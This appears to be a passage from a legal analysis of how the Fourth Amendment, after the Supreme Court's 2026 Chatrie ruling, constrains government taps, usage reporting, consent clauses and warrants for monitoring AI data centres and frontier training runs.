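The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect and obtained a warrant ordering Google to produce the locations of phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. The data came from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Google handed over anonymous records for 19 users, then fuller records for nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

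Six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" obtained, a phrase from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), and pointed out that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. Keeping the extract short does little to protect privacy when officials can choose it afterwards from a database covering everyone.

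Kagan's answer is a problem for the sampling designs. Three hundred one-minute checks would examine five hours of traffic, more than the two hours in *Chatrie*, and that traffic also comes from a complete record. The checks would probably still be a search even if they were selected at random, but random selection does remove the official's power to pick a target, and a court may weigh that heavily when it considers whether the search is reasonable.

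The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data by switching Location History on. The majority rejected this too, reasoning that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to opt in to something, and that they do not surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The majority compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

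Gorsuch would have dropped the privacy test and asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", meaning his personal property. He thought it was, because Google called it the user's information in its terms, and Chatrie could edit it, export it, delete it and expect Google to keep others out. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data after leaving it with Google for certain purposes, much as a diner still owns a car left with a valet.

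Justice Alito's dissent defended the older law. He wrote that an order to produce documents was not a search until the late nineteenth century, and that nobody had Fourth Amendment rights in another company's records until *Carpenter*. He added that the police never received Chatrie's files, only a spreadsheet of facts that Google had drawn from them. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent that said the Court should not have decided the question. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

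Justice Alito's account of the Fourth Amendment's history would help defend a law that orders operators to report figures, since they would have to provide information but the government would not take hold of any property. It would do little to defend a tap, because on his account the amendment originally protected the physical security of a person's property, and an operator loses that security when the government cuts into its cable.

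### From phone locations to compute records

The holding in *Chatrie* covers only historical cell-phone location information, but scholars expect it to spread. Solove (2026) wrote in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that the decision dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine and will force a rethink of many kinds of warrantless data gathering. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Orin Kerr, a Stanford professor who is often more sympathetic to the government, called the opinion expansive and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than at home.

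A tenant could reasonably argue that the Fourth Amendment protects records of its compute use. Phone companies created the records in *Carpenter* for their own purposes, and most customers did not know they existed, so an operator's role in creating a usage log does not by itself defeat the claim. The log also lets officials examine past activity, a capability that troubled the Court in both cases. And a developer can hardly train a frontier model today without using somebody's data centre.

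It would probably still lose. The Court protected location records because they reveal details of a person's family, faith, health and politics. A log showing that a company used 20,000 chips for 90 days reveals none of that. It is much more like the bank records in *Miller*, a list of what a customer bought, when, and for how much. Renting thousands of chips is also not an everyday activity like using a cell phone. Gorsuch's approach leads to the same result, because a tenant cannot edit or delete the operator's billing records or stop the operator from using them.

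For the content of a tenant's work, Gorsuch's opinion may help an AI company more than Kagan's. A judge who reads *Chatrie* as a case about private life might not be persuaded to protect model weights, because they are not intimate. But Gorsuch cites scholarship that "effects" at the founding included commercial goods. Lu notes that Amazon's cloud customers keep full control of what they upload, including how they store and secure it. Rights of that kind made Chatrie's Location History his property.

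Users' prompts come closest to what the majority described. Many people type them into a phone app, and the questions can concern a diagnosis, a divorce or a crime. The best authority against the users is *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, treats the ruling as a sign that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively. But *Kurtz* predates *Chatrie*, and its reasoning now looks fragile. Alito listed search histories among the records whose status the majority had left unclear.

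The operator still has its own rights. The third-party doctrine removes protection from the customer who handed over the information, not from the company that holds it. In *Patel*, hotels objected to police reading their guest registers, and they won. An operator can likewise contest a demand for its usage logs, even if its tenants cannot. When a company such as Google trains its own model in its own building, the doctrine doesn't apply because no third party is involved.

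### Encrypted traffic

Before *Chatrie*, Lu used the third-party doctrine to separate metrics from content. The Fourth Amendment probably does not protect purchase records, usage logs and details of reserved machines, because operators use them in routine business. Lu argues for protecting encrypted content mainly by comparing it to the contents of a locked container. Courts have long held that someone who locks a briefcase can reasonably expect its contents to stay private, and a federal court in Texas compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container. A tenant that pays for confidential computing has similarly taken deliberate steps to keep others out, including the operator.

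Kerr had argued the opposite in a 2001 article, saying that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. On this view, the Fourth Amendment controls the government's access to a communication, not its understanding of what it has lawfully obtained. Police may therefore translate a letter they find in a foreign language or piece together shredded paper they recover from the rubbish. Kerr sees decryption the same way, because the writer took the risk that someone would work out the message.

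Lu reports two replies to Kerr. The first is that encryption excludes people in a way that obscure writing does not, because anyone with enough learning can read a language or a simple code, but a modern encryption key is practically impossible to guess. The second is that the courts in some of Kerr's examples had other grounds for their rulings, such as the owner having thrown the papers away. Lu adds that Kerr wrote before the Supreme Court's main decisions on digital privacy.

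For a tap, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kerr's 2001 argument applies once the government lawfully holds the scrambled data, but a tap must first obtain that data from a private cable in a locked building, and nothing in the argument makes that step lawful. Sealed mail is a better comparison. Since *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), officials have been free to read the outside of a sealed letter but have needed a warrant to open it. Under this comparison, encryption is mainly evidence that the letter was sealed. After *Chatrie*, a tenant may not need even that evidence, because companies can usually read the emails and photographs they store, which are the kinds of records the majority had in mind.

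Kerr's view would matter a great deal if a court decided that copying encrypted traffic was not a search of the tenant, because the copy was unreadable. If the government later obtained the keys or broke the encryption, Kerr's reasoning would let it read years of stored traffic without a further search. A statute that allows the government to keep encrypted copies should therefore specify what happens if those copies become readable.

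### A tap that reports only yes or no

In designs where sealed computers check sampled traffic, officials learn only whether the operator complied. The government could cite two Supreme Court cases to argue that using a device that reveals so little is not a search.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. A federal agent tested a speck for cocaine. The Court held that the test was not a search, because it could disclose only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that fact. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same idea to a trained dog sniffing a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog reacts to drugs and reveals nothing else about what is in the boot.

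The comparison fails first because possessing cocaine is a crime and training a large model is not. A result of "not compliant" might mean a secret training run, but it could equally mean a late form, a corrupted file or a new model that nobody had added to the approved list. A result of "compliant" also reveals lawful activity, namely that the declared work took place. Congress could reduce these differences by making unlicensed training above some threshold a crime and building a check that detects only that crime. No published design is nearly that precise. For example, the traffic meter that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested crossed its alarm threshold when a server was only loading a model.

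How the device gets its answer may also matter. The dog in *Caballes* stood in the open air, and the agent in *Jacobsen* tested powder that FedEx employees had already found, so neither had to open anything private. The sealed computers, however, read users' messages in full before reporting one word about them. An inspector who goes through every drawer in an office has searched it, even if he reports only that he found nothing wrong.

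*Kyllo* supports the same conclusion. Federal agents aimed a thermal imager at a house from the street, and it showed only that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court called this a search even though the image was crude and revealed nothing intimate. The government will answer that *Kyllo* protects the home and that a data centre is an industrial building, which is a fair point against the operator. But the *Chatrie* majority took its rule about the quality and quantity of information from *Kyllo* and applied it to records on Google's servers, so the principle is no longer limited to the home.

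Alito's distinction between files and facts is the government's best remaining argument. If Google's spreadsheet was only a summary of facts, a monitoring check that outputs one word discloses even less. But five justices still found a search, and Gorsuch went further. He thought the government searched Chatrie's data when it made Google "rummage" through it, before any official had read the result. A law that compels an operator to run its tenants' data through a government-approved check closely fits that description.

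Installing even a perfect yes-or-no device could still count as a search under the property test. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police brought a drug-sniffing dog to a suspect's front porch, and the Court held that this was a search because they had physically intruded on his property to gather evidence. It made no difference that the dog could detect only drugs. An operator can make the same argument about an unwanted splitter on its cable.

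### Copying and hashing

A tap might copy data for years before anyone examines it, so it matters whether the copying alone triggers the Fourth Amendment. The Amendment covers seizures as well as searches, and *Jacobsen* defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Copying fits that definition badly because the owner still has the original and may never notice.

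Courts have divided on whether copying information seizes it. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an officer who wrote down a stereo's serial numbers had not seized anything, although he did conduct a search when he moved the equipment a few inches to see them. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) that internet companies did not seize a user's account when they preserved copies at the government's request, partly because he could still use it. Colorado's highest court disagreed in *People v. Seymour* (2023), holding that police meaningfully interfered with a man's interest in his search history by copying it. Justice Gorsuch cited *Seymour* with approval in *Chatrie*.

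The Colorado view seems better suited to a tap. Much of the value of private data lies in keeping it from other people, and its owner loses that value as soon as someone else has a readable copy. A company whose model weights have leaked, for example, still has the weights but no longer has exclusive access to them.

Whether hashing is a search is a closer question, because the government ends up with numbers it cannot read. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), an investigator hashed every file on a suspect's hard drive and compared the results with a list of known child-abuse images. The government argued that this was not a search because nobody had opened a file, but a federal district court in Pennsylvania disagreed. The ruling binds no other court, and recording hashes without comparing them to anything reveals less than the investigator learned in *Crist*, although the reason for keeping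 the hashes is to compare them.

The two sides disagree about whether a machine can conduct a search by itself. Kerr proposed in 2005 that a search of computer data happens when information about it reaches a human being. On that theory, the tap can process every message on the link without searching any of them, and a search begins only when an official sees a result. The rule works for an officer copying one hard drive, but applied to a permanent tap, it would let the government build a complete index of a data centre's traffic without constitutional objection until it looked something up. That result is in tension with the Court's concern in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* about databases that let officials search backwards in time.

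A cautious legislature would assume that the search begins when the device takes in readable content and would treat hashing as a safeguard that makes the search more reasonable. The government would then need a warrant or an exception from the tap's first day. That way, it would not learn after years of collecting data that it had needed one all along.

### Each party's claim, by type of data

Fourth Amendment rights are personal. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that passengers could not contest the search of a car in which they claimed no interest. Alito cited *Rakas* in *Chatrie* to dismiss the relevance of a church inside the police's circle on the map. An operator therefore cannot win by pointing to its users' private messages, and people whose writing ended up in a training dataset probably have no claim when the government copies the developer's file. But the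 majority in *Chatrie* mentioned the church when it considered what Location History could reveal. A court deciding what kind of device a tap is may consider everything the tap could expose, even if only one company is suing.

The table assumes that a federal agency acts without a warrant or anyone's consent, that any tap is attached to the operator's own equipment, and that the tenant rents the machines. A company that is both operator and tenant has whichever claim is stronger.

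| Type of data | Operator | Tenant | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported totals, such as chips used and length of a run | Can contest an unreasonable demand for its own records | Probably no search | No search |
| Customer's name and payment details | Can contest an unreasonable demand for its own records | Probably no search (*Miller*) | No search, unless the user is also the customer |
| Traffic volume measured by a tap | Probably a search (*Jones*) | Probably no search | No search |
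| Headers copied by a tap | Probably a search (*Jones*) | Probably no search (*Smith*) | Probably no search; unsettled if addresses track a person over time |
| Readable prompts and answers | Search | Probably a search | Very probably a search (*Warshak*, *Chatrie*) |
| Encrypted content | Probably a search (*Jones*) | Probably a search, though Kerr's argument could free later decryption | Probably a search, with the same doubt |
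| Datasets and model weights | Search | Very probably a search | Probably no claim |
| Gradients and activations | Search | Probably a search | Unsettled, and only if the chips are answering that user's query |
| Hashes of content | Probably a search (*Jones*) | Unsettled until someone uses them to check content | Unsettled until someone uses them to check content |
| Yes-or-no verdict on sampled content | Probably a search (*Jones*, *Jardines*) | Probably a search, because the check reads the content | Probably a search if the sample includes that user's messages |

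## Having companies do the monitoring, or consent to it

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies, and officials with valid consent need neither a warrant nor grounds for suspicion. Congress might therefore hope to avoid the warrant question by having operators run the taps or getting companies to agree to them. Most of the relevant law comes from criminal cases about internet companies that scan customers' files for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires those companies to report such material when they learn of it but does not require them to look for it.

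### When a company searches for the government

The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a private company becomes the government's agent, so the lower courts have developed their own. According to Lu, courts in the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits consider whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the company's search, and whether the company meant to help the government or to further its own ends. Under the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), a defendant has to prevail on both points. The First Circuit also considers how much officials instigated and controlled the search.

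Under the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), a defendant can win by showing that the company performed a function that traditionally belongs to government alone, that the government compelled or strongly encouraged the search, or that the company worked closely enough with officials. Lu places the Eighth Circuit in the same group. But according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mark Ringland (8th Cir. July 2020)* (2020), that court considered whether the government knew of the searches, whether it requested them and whether the company acted in its own interest. Wisconsin's highest court considers all the circumstances, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin.

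The choice of test matters most when a company has its own reasons to search. Rosenschein had uploaded images to Chatstep, a chatroom service that compared uploads with known abuse images because it feared losing users and advertisers. Chatstep found the matching software through a web search and applied twice before getting approval to use it. The Tenth Circuit treated Chatstep as a private party even though it gave the government direct access to its logs, partly because this arrangement saved the company time. An operator that taps its own network to catch intruders and chooses to share the alerts could rely on the same reasoning. But in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that a private party with purposes of its own can still be a government agent.

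### A duty to report and a duty to look

The Sixth Circuit case began with two files attached to a Gmail message in 2015. Google's software found that their hashes matched images its staff had already identified as child abuse. The company sent an automated report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, and the report eventually reached a detective in Kentucky. William Miller argued that Google had acted for the government because federal law obliged it to report. The court disagreed because the statute required Google to report images it knew about but expressly said that it need not scan for them. The judges added that citizens at common law had a duty to report felonies they knew of, and that it would be odd to think this made them all government actors.

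A statute requiring operators to run taps would compel the copying, so the government would know about it and the operator would mainly be trying to comply. The Supreme Court treated drug tests as government searches where federal rules required railways to carry them out. In circuits where motive matters, the government could point out that operators' own policies already forbid malicious uses of their machines. Lu doubts that this would be enough for detailed monitoring, because the leading cloud companies give no public sign of examining the models their customers train. Monitoring that started only when a law required it would be hard to describe as the company's own idea, and a ban on malicious use doesn't explain why an operator would copy every packet.

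Informal pressure could have the same effect as a statute, because significant encouragement can count as compulsion under the Sixth Circuit's approach. The White House task force that gave developers a deadline for hiring outside auditors could make a similar request about taps. A challenger would cite that request as evidence that the operator had no real choice.

Using a private body as the inspector may not help either. The Tenth Circuit concluded that NCMEC, though private, was acting for the government when it opened a user's email. Congress funds NCMEC to fight the spread of abuse images, and it seeks tips partly to assist law enforcement. A court could take the same view of the licensed verifiers in the *FRONTIER Act* because a statute would give them access, even though developers would pay them.

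A duty to report from existing business records has a much better chance of surviving a court challenge. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think the billing information and basic technical data that operators already have on how customers use the hardware are probably enough to work out whether a job is a large training run and how much compute it used. Operators would need direct access to the customer's code and data to check what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

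Such a law would still compel the operator to act, but only to disclose what it already knew. The third-party doctrine would defeat most objections from its tenants. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash ones. On that precedent, Congress could require operators to keep ordinary usage logs for several years. If it also required new measurements of what a tenant's jobs were doing, the operator would be searching on the government's orders.

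### What officials may open after an automated flag

Even if an operator searches on its own initiative, officials without a warrant may repeat its search but not extend it. In the Tenth Circuit's case, AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images, going further than AOL had. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer viewed email attachments that nobody at Google had opened, and the court held that this too exceeded the private search.

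Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a computer has matched but no person has opened. The Sixth Circuit let the detective view Miller's files because the match made it virtually certain that he would see only what Google's staff had already seen. The Fifth Circuit agrees, and so does the Eleventh Circuit, which reasoned in *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (July 2026) that a hash is more than a label because software computes it from the file's entire contents. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit compared a digital file to a sealed envelope and faulted the government for offering no evidence of how accurate Google's matching was.

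Even the more permissive rulings would do little to support compute monitoring. A matched image is a copy of something a person has already examined, whereas an alarm about a suspicious training run is an automated guess about work nobody has seen. Officials who opened the tenant's data to check would learn far more than the alarm had revealed. The closest parallel to the image cases would be a search for one known file, such as a stolen set of model weights. Lu suggests that operators could have staff review flagged runs before reporting them, but warns that they would need independent business reasons. Otherwise the review could itself become a government search.

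### Terms of service as consent

Nearly every major digital platform reserves the right to scan or review users' content, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz. Prosecutors argue, and some courts have agreed, that customers who accept such terms have consented to a search or can no longer expect privacy. Lu cites *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), in which a federal district court in California found that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his OneDrive folders, and a similar Minnesota ruling about Dropbox. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), a Wisconsin appeals court reached the same result for Snapchat in *State v. Gasper*. The state's supreme court then decided the case on private-search grounds instead.

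Recent federal appeals decisions mostly favour users. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit noted that Google said only that it "may" review content and asked users not to assume that it did. The court left open whether broader and more emphatic terms could end a user's expectation of privacy. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that hotel guests expect housekeeping, but not the police, to enter their rooms. It also reasoned that Katz kept his privacy even though telephone companies could monitor calls for illegal conduct. It declined to follow a 2003 Eleventh Circuit ruling that a customer had no expectation of privacy after FedEx warned that it might open packages.

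The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States*, ask it to decide whether, after *Chatrie*, agreeing to such terms authorises a warrantless government search. *Chatrie* helps them because the majority refused to treat opting in to a service as giving up privacy. The Court also scheduled the Snapchat user's petition for its conference of 28 September, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

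Cloud operators' terms give the government an even weaker argument for consent. Lu finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not say in their policies that they will actively monitor content for law enforcement. Operators could rewrite their terms to say so. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal district court in New York was willing to find consent where a policy made clear that the provider would actively assist law enforcement, but not where it mentioned law enforcement only in passing.

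Congress might go further and require operators to warn customers that the government monitors the network. In *United States v. Simons* (2000), a CIA division had told its employees that it would audit their internet use, and the Fourth Circuit held that they could not expect privacy. It has since explained that the warning mattered because it came from the government. But the government in *Simons* was also the employer. The Supreme Court suggested in *Smith v. Maryland* that officials could not eliminate the privacy of the home by announcing on national television that they would enter without warrants. A compulsory notice in private data centres looks more like that announcement than like an employer's policy.

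### Consent on behalf of tenants and users

Consent also has to come from someone entitled to give it. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk cannot consent to a police search of a guest's room. Nor can a landlord consent to the search of a tenant's flat. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), people who share access to property, or control over it, can consent to its search. An operator can therefore hand over its own billing records and let an agency attach a splitter to its own cable, in which case it would have no claim under *Jones*. It has much less authority over the datasets and model weights that a tenant keeps on rented machines, and almost none if the tenant uses confidential computing, because the operator then has no access to them.

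The operator could ask its tenants to consent in their contracts. A developer renting thousands of chips has lawyers and can negotiate, so its signature should count for more than a consumer's click on an app's terms. But consent must be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a woman who let officers in after they claimed to have a warrant had merely submitted to their authority. If a statute required a monitoring clause in every cloud contract, tenants could argue that they had also submitted to authority rather than consented.

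A company that trains its own models in its own buildings can consent to a search of its own weights and code, but its power to consent for its users is less certain. In *United States v. White* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed agents to listen to a suspect through a radio hidden on an informant, because people who confide in others take the risk that their listeners will repeat what they hear. A prosecutor could argue that the developer is likewise a party to the user's conversation and can let the government listen. That argument might work for one user's exchanges, but applying it to everyone who uses a chatbot would conflict with the reasoning in *Chatrie*. A legislature would therefore be unwise to rely on the developer's consent at a site that answers queries from the public.

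### Consent in exchange for a benefit

Governments can also ask for consent in return for something a company wants. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits these bargains. Under it, the government may not withhold a benefit from people because they insist on a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. Courts do not apply the doctrine uniformly. The Supreme Court requires a condition on a building permit to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them (*Dolan v. City of Tigard*, 1994), but it has no equivalent formula for searches.

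Courts have given the government a lot of leeway as a buyer. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a contractor doing experimental work on aircraft wings for the Navy had agreed to inspections of his accounts. Government agents used that access to gather evidence of fraud, and the Supreme Court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in business documents related to the contract. The Defense Department now asks for more from contractors that handle its sensitive information. After a cyber incident, a standard clause requires them to keep relevant recordings of network traffic for at least 90 days and to give the department access for forensic analysis on request. That clause comes close to a tap, but it applies after an incident and to the affected systems. A permanent tap on all of a contractor's machines would be a much larger demand.

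Outside government contracting, courts give less weight to signed consent. *Wyman v. James* (1971) did allow New York to stop welfare payments to a mother who refused home visits from a caseworker, but in *United States v. Scott* (2006) a federal appeals court held that a man's agreement to drug tests and searches as a condition of pretrial release did not by itself make a search reasonable. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), another appeals court held that a consent clause in racing workers' licence applications did not justify warrantless searches of their dormitory rooms. Data centres have weaker protection than bedrooms, but under either appeals court ruling a court would still examine whether the tap itself was reasonable.

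### Conditions that could reach frontier developers

A federal contract is the easiest starting point. By July 2025 the Defense Department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A monitoring condition limited to machines doing government work would fit *Zap* well, but developers could do that work in a separate facility and train their frontier models elsewhere. Extending the tap to the whole company would be riskier. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), a free-speech case, the Court held that funding conditions may define a programme but may not control what recipients do outside it. A company building a $10 billion data centre could also afford to turn down a $200 million contract.

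The government is in a better position on federal land, because as landlord it can reserve the right to install equipment before anyone signs the lease. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres. An operator that knowingly leased a site with a tap would struggle to argue that the device was a trespass. But the operator's tenants and users would not have signed the lease, and developers could build on private land instead.

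The government could also make taps a condition of authorising chip exports to foreign data centres. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme under which approved foreign data centres could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted on-site reviews, and taps could be added to those terms. The legal risk is lower abroad because *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property in another country. American companies with sites abroad would have a stronger claim. But a developer that buys chips in the United States and uses them there needs no export licence, so this condition would miss most domestic training.

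Tax relief could cover far more sites. Congress could, for example, let AI facilities keep the deduction at issue in Senator Warner's data-centre tax bill only if they host a tap. Companies could decline and pay more tax, so their consent would look more voluntary than it would under a licence. But a condition on a tax benefit can still be unconstitutional. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that denied a property-tax exemption to veterans who refused a loyalty oath.

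Only a licence to train or release frontier models would reach every developer, and a company that refused its terms would have to leave the business. Two property-rights cases bear on whether the government could make monitoring a condition of that licence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court allowed the government to require trade-secret safety data from companies that wanted to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to surrender part of their crop, noting that raisins, unlike pesticides, are "a healthy snack". The government would argue that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins. Even if a court agreed, *Monsanto* might not cover monitoring, because it concerned data that companies submitted themselves, not a government device on their premises.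 When Maine made trackers a condition of lobster-boat licences, the courts applied the rules for closely regulated industries. A court would probably analyse an AI licence in the same way, even if the developer had agreed to the monitoring.

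## Obtaining a warrant or a prior review

An agency that cannot get an operator's consent can ask a judge for a warrant. This is the safest legal basis for a tap, because the Supreme Court presumes that a search without a warrant is unreasonable. An administrative warrant does not require the agency to suspect anybody. But the Court designed these warrants for short visits by building inspectors, and it has never decided whether such a warrant can authorise a device that copies data for months.

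### Inspection warrants without suspicion

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on an annual visit heard that a tenant named Camara was living in a ground-floor unit, which the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. He challenged the prosecution, and in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant. The Court reasoned that when an inspector arrives without a warrant, the occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector has authority, and can find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

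Camara also argued that the city needed probable cause to believe that his own home violated the housing code. The Court disagreed because a city can enforce such a code only by inspecting every building, including those it has no reason to suspect. A judge may therefore issue a warrant if the inspection follows "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", which may be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

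On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement to business premises. Seattle had convicted a man for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse.

The U.S. Supreme Court next considered federal workplace inspections, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused entry because the inspector had no warrant. The Court held by five votes to three that OSHA needed one. OSHA could get a warrant by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral factors, such as how workers are spread across industries and how often each type of business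 needs a visit.

An AI agency could easily write such a plan by listing every data centre above a certain amount of compute, then monitoring them all in turn or choosing some by lot. Justifying the lower standard of probable cause would be harder, because the Court gave three reasons for it in *Camara* and they apply unevenly to a tap. First, housing inspections had a long history of public and judicial acceptance, which AI taps lack. Second, nothing else was likely to find hazards such as faulty wiring, which cannot be seen from the street. The government could argue that nothing but a tap is likely to find a secret training run, but operators would reply that usage reports or traffic meters might be enough. Third, the inspections intruded only slightly on privacy, because they were not personal and did not look for evidence of crime. A tap on a training cluster's storage links might meet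 that description, but a perimeter tap that copies people's questions about their illnesses or divorces would not.

Some justices have objected to the compromise. Justice Clark, dissenting in 1967, predicted that judges would rubber-stamp these warrants. Justice Stevens pointed out in his *Barlow's* dissent that the Constitution forbids warrants without probable cause, and thought the Court should have asked only whether OSHA's warrantless inspections were reasonable. If a court adopted his view, warrantless monitoring would be easier to defend, but a cautious agency would lose the special warrant it would want to rely on.

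### Months of interception on one application

A week after *Camara*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Berger v. New York* (1967), an electronic eavesdropping case unrelated to *New York v. Burger*, the later case about a junkyard. Prosecutors investigating bribes for liquor licences had obtained a judge's order to put a recording device in a lawyer's office for 60 days. They used what they heard to get a second 60-day order for another man's office, where about two weeks of recording exposed a conspiracy involving Ralph Berger.

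The Court struck down New York's law even though it required a judge's approval and a sworn statement that the recording might produce evidence of crime. The law did not require police to identify a particular crime or the conversations they wanted. It allowed two months of round-the-clock recording on a single showing of probable cause, though the Court considered this a series of searches. Police could get an extension without fresh evidence by saying it was in the public interest, and they did not have to stop once they had recorded what they were looking for. They also did not have to notify the people they recorded, give a special reason for secrecy, or report back to the judge on what they had recorded.

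Congress wrote most of the missing safeguards into the Wiretap Act of 1968. A wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, each extension needs a new application, and investigators must try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations. They must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Courts can issue these orders only to investigate listed crimes, so an AI agency could not use them for routine monitoring. Because the Act prohibits most other interception, a law requiring taps that read content would have to create an exception to the Act.

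The government could argue that *Berger* does not apply to an AI tap, because that case involved a hidden microphone in a criminal investigation, whereas the data centre's operator would know about the tap and the agency would be enforcing a regulation. But *Berger*'s objection to a long series of searches on a single showing of probable cause does not depend on their purpose, and *Camara* rejected the idea that civil inspections involve only minor Fourth Amendment interests. The two cases are awkward to combine, because an agency following *Camara* needs no suspicion, while *Berger* requires reason to believe that someone has committed a particular crime.

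The most likely way for a court to reconcile them is to look at what the device copies. A judge could reasonably issue an administrative warrant for a device that counts bytes or records internal addresses, provided the warrant had an end date. Hashing samples of a company's own training data is harder to justify, but a judge might allow it for short periods under strict limits. Recording the public's readable conversations with a chatbot would probably need a warrant of the kind described in *Berger*, and no agency will have probable cause against every user.

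### A chance to object before complying

*Patel* offers a less demanding alternative to a warrant. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* describes a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to record information about their guests, keep it for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. Refusal could bring up to six months in jail, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. A group of motel owners sued, complaining that late-night checks disturbed the families who ran the motels.

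The Court ruled 5–4 for the motels. The city could still require them to keep the registers, but it had to allow precompliance review of an officer's demand to see them. This requirement is modest because, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains, no hearing is needed if the owner complies, and an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can seize the register until the dispute is over. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that the new procedure might look more like a subpoena than a warrant.

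An administrative subpoena is a written demand for records that an agency official can issue without going to a judge. The company can ask a court to cancel or narrow it before facing any penalty. As the Court summarised in *See*, the demand must be limited in scope, relevant to a lawful purpose and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome. These rules go back to *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a minimum-wage case in which the Court treated a subpoena as less intrusive than an actual search because the company looks for the records itself and can object before handing them over. Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* cites a 2002 Justice Department count of more than 300 statutes that give agencies this power.

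Judges usually defer to the agency when a company does object. In the Ninth Circuit's *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026), a health-care provider argued that the Justice Department had issued a subpoena to advance the President's aim of ending gender-affirming care. The court presumed that the department had acted properly and found that the provider had not met its "heavy burden" of proving otherwise. Just Security notes that other courts have cancelled similar subpoenas because they were issued for an improper purpose, so the right to object has some value.

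A right to object would also fix the seven-day notice period in Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act. If developers could use those days to ask a judge to review a demand for model weights, and daily fines did not begin until the judge had ruled, the procedure would be much closer to the one the Court required in *Patel*.

A subpoena, however, can require a company to produce records but does not authorise officials to enter a building and fit a tap to a cable. *See* and *Barlow's* require a warrant for such entry if the owner objects. A subpoena would work better in designs where the operator runs the meter, or keeps the original data and produces selected parts for the government to check against its hashes.

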